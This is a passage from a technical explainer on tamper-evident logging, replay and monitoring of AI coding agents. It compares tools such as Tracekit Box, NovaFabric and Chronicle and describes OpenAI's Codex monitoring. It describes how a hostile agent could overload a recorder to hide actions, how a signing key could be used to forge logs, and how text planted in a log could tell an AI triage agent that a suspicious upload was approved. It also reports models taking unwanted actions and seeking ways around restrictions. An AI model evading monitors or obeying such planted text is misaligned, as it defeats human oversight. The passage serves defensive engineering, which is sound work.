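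For n records, such an inclusion proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. Ghosh's example comes from a tree of 5,978 records. Since log₂ 5,978 is about 12.5, the longest proof has 13 hashes, or 416 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

Tracekit Box uses both structures. Its signer keeps the records of all jobs in one tree, and each job also has its own chain. To check one job, the verifier checks the signature on each of the job's records, follows the chain from start to finish, and confirms that the first and last records are in the tree. A developer can therefore give an auditor the log of one job without handing over the others.

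A dishonest operator could still keep two trees and show a different one to each auditor. The usual defence is a witness, an independent machine that signs each new root only if the tree still contains every earlier entry. None of this prevents someone from erasing the whole log, which destroys the evidence unless another copy exists. That copy is best kept in storage that doesn't allow changes.

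### Who could still forge a record

A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed the record, not that the record is true. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, a paper on his open-source recorder for agent runs, acknowledges that anyone holding the signing key can sign a false log and no later check will detect it. What a verified log is worth therefore depends on who can reach the key. Ghosh distinguishes four arrangements:

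| Where the signer runs | Who could sign a false record |
|---|---|
| under the same account as Tracekit Box | any program running under that account |
| on the same machine, under its own account | the machine's administrator, or anyone who controls the signer's account |
| as above, with a witness on another machine | the same people, but the witness would expose later changes to records it has covered |
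| inside a GitHub Actions job | the job itself |

An agent confined to the micro-VM can't reach the key in the first three. But an orchestrator on the host that runs under the same account might reach it, and could then forge the record of who approved its connections.

A signer on a separate machine would be safer, but Tracekit Box doesn't support that yet. NovaFabric can also get a timestamp from an outside authority, which signs the log's hash together with the current time. This makes it hard to backdate a false log, but someone could still sign a false log on the day.

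### When a record can't be kept

If the recorder fails, the job can either stop or continue without a complete log. Tracekit Box usually stops the job. It won't start without a signer, and if the signer stops responding, it refuses every later command and connection. If it can't store an important record, such as the use of a secret, it stops the micro-VM and tries to record the loss. It counts less important records that it leaves out. For example, it records only 20 of its own connection refusals a second and then logs how many more there were, so a script can't flood the log with failed requests.

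By default, NovaFabric instead drops or summarises events when it can't keep up, because Seyedkazemi Ardebili's rule is that recording must never block the agent's work. In ten test scenarios, it captured every expected model call and every call to an external tool server, but on average only 65% of the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced. Most of the gap comes from events it doesn't yet support. The tests also exposed an error handler that silently discarded some network events, a bug Seyedkazemi Ardebili has since fixed.

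Developers can reasonably let a log drop events if they use it only to improve performance, but this is a poor choice for recording a hostile agent, which could overload the recorder before doing something it wants to hide. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a missing field may mean that the event didn't happen, that the recorder omitted it, or that an older format represented it differently. A reader can rule out an omission by the recorder only if the recorder stops the job or marks the gap whenever it loses data.

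### Tracekit Box's tests

Tracekit Box passed 13 end-to-end checks in 28.5 seconds, including the time to download the sandbox image and start the micro-VM. In one check, the signer rejected a command to kill it before the command started. In another, Tracekit Box exported a 64-record log that passed verification. A separate test confirmed that the system won't start without a signer.

Ghosh also published a demonstration log with 102 signed records. Of these, 46 are decisions about seven commands and 39 connections, and another 46 give the outcomes. The remaining ten cover the settings, two refused connections, one approval request, one use of a secret, and the run's start and end. The signer's standard rules flagged all 39 connections as suspicious without blocking any, so the warnings don't help a reviewer find a dangerous one.

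These results are good evidence that the log works in the cases Ghosh planned for. He built the system and wrote the tests himself, a person typed the commands in the demonstration, and he didn't test the log against a live attacker. Every log he published was signed either under the weakest local setup in the table or inside a GitHub job. He hasn't measured how much signing slows a job.

### Three kinds of replay

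People use "replay" for three different things. The simplest is to read a session back step by step without running anything. The second is to run some of the code again while a program supplies the recorded responses of the model and tools. The third is to let the agent work through the same task again under changed safeguards. They need different information:

| What to capture | Reading back | Re-running with recorded responses | Re-running under changed safeguards |
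|---|---|---|---|
| Image digest, a hash identifying the sandbox's software | to know which versions ran | to rebuild the environment | to rebuild the environment |
| Model outputs | to see what led to each action | every one, exact and in order | to compare with the new run |
| Tool responses | to see what the agent read | every one that won't run live | for services that can't run again |
| Clock | to order the events | every time the code read it | the starting time |
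| Random seeds | not needed | for code that runs live | useful, but no guarantee |

Both kinds of re-run also need the project's original files, and the third needs the prompt, the tool definitions and the model's exact version and settings. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends recording both the settings a developer requested and those the software sent to the model provider, since the two can differ.

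Tracekit Box's log is suited only to the first kind. It contains the image digest but not the text of model calls, so a program can't use it to supply the model's answers. A team that wants the other kinds has to record much more and protect the recorded data.

A re-run can also repeat the original damage. If the agent deleted a branch on GitHub, a replay with live tools and a working token may delete it again. NovaFabric classifies tools by the harm they could do and replaces those above a chosen level with harmless stand-ins. The replay should also run in a sandbox, without real credentials.

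### Why a second run differs

Calling the model again to replay a session usually produces a different one. A language model normally picks each token at random from a weighted list. Developers can set it to always pick the most likely token, but *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) notes that even then the results aren't exactly reproducible. One reason is that servers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks. Using the same random seed repeats the random choices but doesn't fix the rounding, and the provider may have updated the model since the original session.

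The agent's environment changes too, including web pages, package versions and databases. A small difference early in a session can lead to a different command, whose output then becomes part of every later prompt. If each step had a 99% chance of matching the original, a 100-step session would match throughout only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Bühler and colleagues measured this variation by running each of 77 tasks three times. They scored how similar the commands, files and hosts were between runs, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical proportions. Repeated runs of the same task with GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.60 on average. On one task, GLM-5.3-Flash called the download tool `curl` 32 times in one run and never in the other two, yet all three runs passed the tests.

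### Re-running with recorded responses

Replaying recorded responses avoids the problem because the replay doesn't call the model again. Chawla and Koul's tool, Chronicle, saves the input and output each time an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. During a replay, the developer selects which of these points run live with new code, and Chronicle supplies the recorded output for the rest.

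Replaying logs is useful for testing a new sandbox rule. Suppose hidden instructions led the agent to delete a colleague's branch, and the team has since added a proxy rule against deletions. The team can replay the model's original request while running the updated proxy, with a test server in place of GitHub, to see whether the rule would have blocked the deletion. They can repeat the test after every change to the proxy.

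Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents, including one in which a trading agent sold about $190,000 of shares when the user had asked for about $1,000. In all six, the replay test failed on the unsafe code and passed on the corrected code. They then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools. The tests detected 51, and none of the changes they missed allowed the recorded unsafe action. A test that replaced every step with its recorded output detected none of the changes, because it never ran the tool.

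Recording took 23 microseconds per step and at most 1.44 KB of storage. With a real model on a laptop, calls averaged 3,136 milliseconds with recording and 3,045 without, a difference well within normal variation. Storage would probably be much higher for a coding agent, since the incidents had only three steps and the main tests used simulated models. A prompt of 50,000 tokens takes roughly 200 KB, so saving 500 in full would take about 100 MB. Most of each prompt repeats the previous one, so a recorder could save only the new part.

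Replay works only if the recorder has captured every source of variation. In NovaFabric's September evaluation, replays used recorded model responses and made no live model calls, but the tools still ran live, and only two of the ten tool-using jobs finished. In an October report on a later version, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) says NovaFabric can now supply recorded tool responses too, and ends the replay with an error if the new run departs from the log. He hasn't repeated the evaluation with these changes.

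A replay should stop at such a mismatch. If new code makes the agent request a file it didn't open in the original run, the log contains no result for that request, and returning the next recorded result would produce nonsense. Chronicle stops when a step occurs more or fewer times than in the original, but it can miss a change in the order of steps. It also can't yet record parallel tool calls, which many coding agents make.

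*AgentReplay* (2026) replays recorded sessions to compare the speed of systems that run language models. It reproduces the original tokens and waits as long as each tool took, without having the agent choose its actions again. This keeps the workload the same for every system, but it can't show how an agent would respond to a new safeguard.

### Re-running under changed safeguards

In July 2026, OpenAI reported using a replay of the third kind to test the monitor built for its persistent model. It recreated a small set of past internal sessions in which the model had taken unwanted actions, then ran the model again with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

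OpenAI cautions that the model may not repeat an unwanted action, because of randomness and imperfections in the recreated environment. A session in which the model behaves well doesn't test whether the monitor can catch bad behaviour, so this kind of test needs many runs and a count of how often the bad behaviour recurred. OpenAI didn't publish the number of sessions or the proportion caught, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

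Feeding the original recording to the new monitor is a useful second test, since the recording is certain to contain the unwanted action. But a recording can't show what the model would do after the monitor blocked that action, so a model known to look for ways around restrictions also has to be tested in a live run.

### Logs in daily use at OpenAI

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company monitors the coding agents its staff use. Codex exports events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs to other systems. These events include users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and connections that the network proxy allowed or blocked. OpenAI can collect them in the same central system as its other security logs.

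Codex's events come from the harness, so they are not an independent record of what a command did. OpenAI pairs them with security software on the employee's computer. If the software reports unusual activity, an AI triage agent reads the Codex logs to find out what the user asked for and what Codex did. It passes its analysis to the security team, which assesses whether the activity was expected, a harmless mistake or a reason to investigate further.

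The security software can detect that a program opened a key file even if the Codex log contains only `npm install`. The Codex log can show that the user had asked for a library update, a task that gives no reason to open that file. OpenAI also uses the logs to find rules that cause too many prompts or blocks.

### Secrets and personal data in logs

Logs detailed enough to check and replay are themselves sensitive. OpenAI's example settings turn on recording of users' prompts. According to a developer's note in the Codex code, found in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex, OpenAI's internal security logs are deliberately rich in content and include tool inputs and outputs. Such logs can contain source code, customer records and any passwords that commands print. An attacker who can't reach the sandbox might find it easier to steal the logs.

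Logs are safest when they never contain secrets. Tracekit Box logs only a secret's name and destination, but a password that nobody registered as a secret could still appear in a logged command line. Chronicle removes sensitive values before it saves anything, which is better than cleaning the log later, when copies may already exist. For replay, each value also needs the same placeholder throughout the log, because code that compares two customer IDs will behave differently if the same ID has two placeholders.

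NovaFabric adds a signed statement of what its scanner removed and where. Seyedkazemi Ardebili repaired the scanner's rules and then tested it with 14 types of planted credential. It removed them all and left nine harmless lookalikes in place. He stresses that the statement doesn't prove that no secret remains, because it covers only what the scanner recognised. Names in free text are harder to find than credentials, so it helps if the sandbox contains only masked or invented records from the start.

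A hash chain makes it hard to delete data, because removing a customer's details from a record breaks every hash that follows. The recorder can avoid this by keeping personal details in a separate encrypted file and putting only a hash of them in the chain. The team can then delete the file without breaking the chain. The hash needs a random salt that the team deletes along with the file, because otherwise somebody could recover a phone number by hashing every possible number. Tracekit Box's exported logs replace the content of some entries with a salted, keyed hash.

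This also allows different retention periods. Decisions, host names and hashes take little space and reveal relatively little, so a team might keep them for a year or more. It could delete full prompts and tool outputs much sooner, but not before it has a realistic chance to notice a problem. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A 30-day limit might have erased the details of that session by then. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends setting rules for each field, so that a team can limit who may read it, encrypt it or permanently remove its secrets.

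### Hostile text in a log

An attacker who controls a web page, file name or error message that the agent encounters can write part of the log. If an AI triage agent reads that log, the attacker could use hidden text to tell it that the user had approved a suspicious upload. Bühler and colleagues give this as one reason to apply fixed rules to system calls instead of asking a language model to judge the session. In OpenAI's arrangement, a person reviews the triage agent's analysis but may not notice if it leaves something out.

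The triage agent should have no tools that can change anything, and it shouldn't be able to close an alert on its own. Separating facts by origin also helps. Tracekit Box marks some entries as trusted, such as a person's approval, and others as untrusted because they depend on what the micro-VM sent. As long as a fixed program checks the label, a claim of approval inside a web page can't pass for the real approval record.

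Ordinary software can also mishandle a hostile log. If a log has one event per line, a file name containing a line break can create a false event unless the recorder encodes the line break. NovaFabric treats a finished recording as untrusted input because the job may have planted links in the folder to other files on the reader's machine. It removes these links and records that it found them.

### From a record to a stop

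If an action is recorded before it happens, the signer can refuse it, whereas a record made afterwards only helps if somebody acts on it. AgentSpy, for example, lets an attack finish inside its micro-VM so that researchers can see every step. This is useful for testing an unfamiliar set of instructions, but its alerts don't protect a live job.

Even an order to stop takes time to work. Tracekit Box can go up to 15 seconds between checks for such orders, and in that time a script sending at 100 megabits per second could transfer nearly 190 MB to an allowed host. People usually take much longer to respond. On 20 September, for example, OpenAI's alert came within minutes, but the model ran for hours.

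A secret's placeholder in the wrong part of a request justifies an automatic pause because it has few innocent explanations. The same is usually true of a decoy customer's address in outgoing traffic. Other events need more context. A request to a cloud metadata address is suspicious, but some cloud tools make one automatically when they find no credentials, so the proxy can refuse it and let the job continue while a person investigates.
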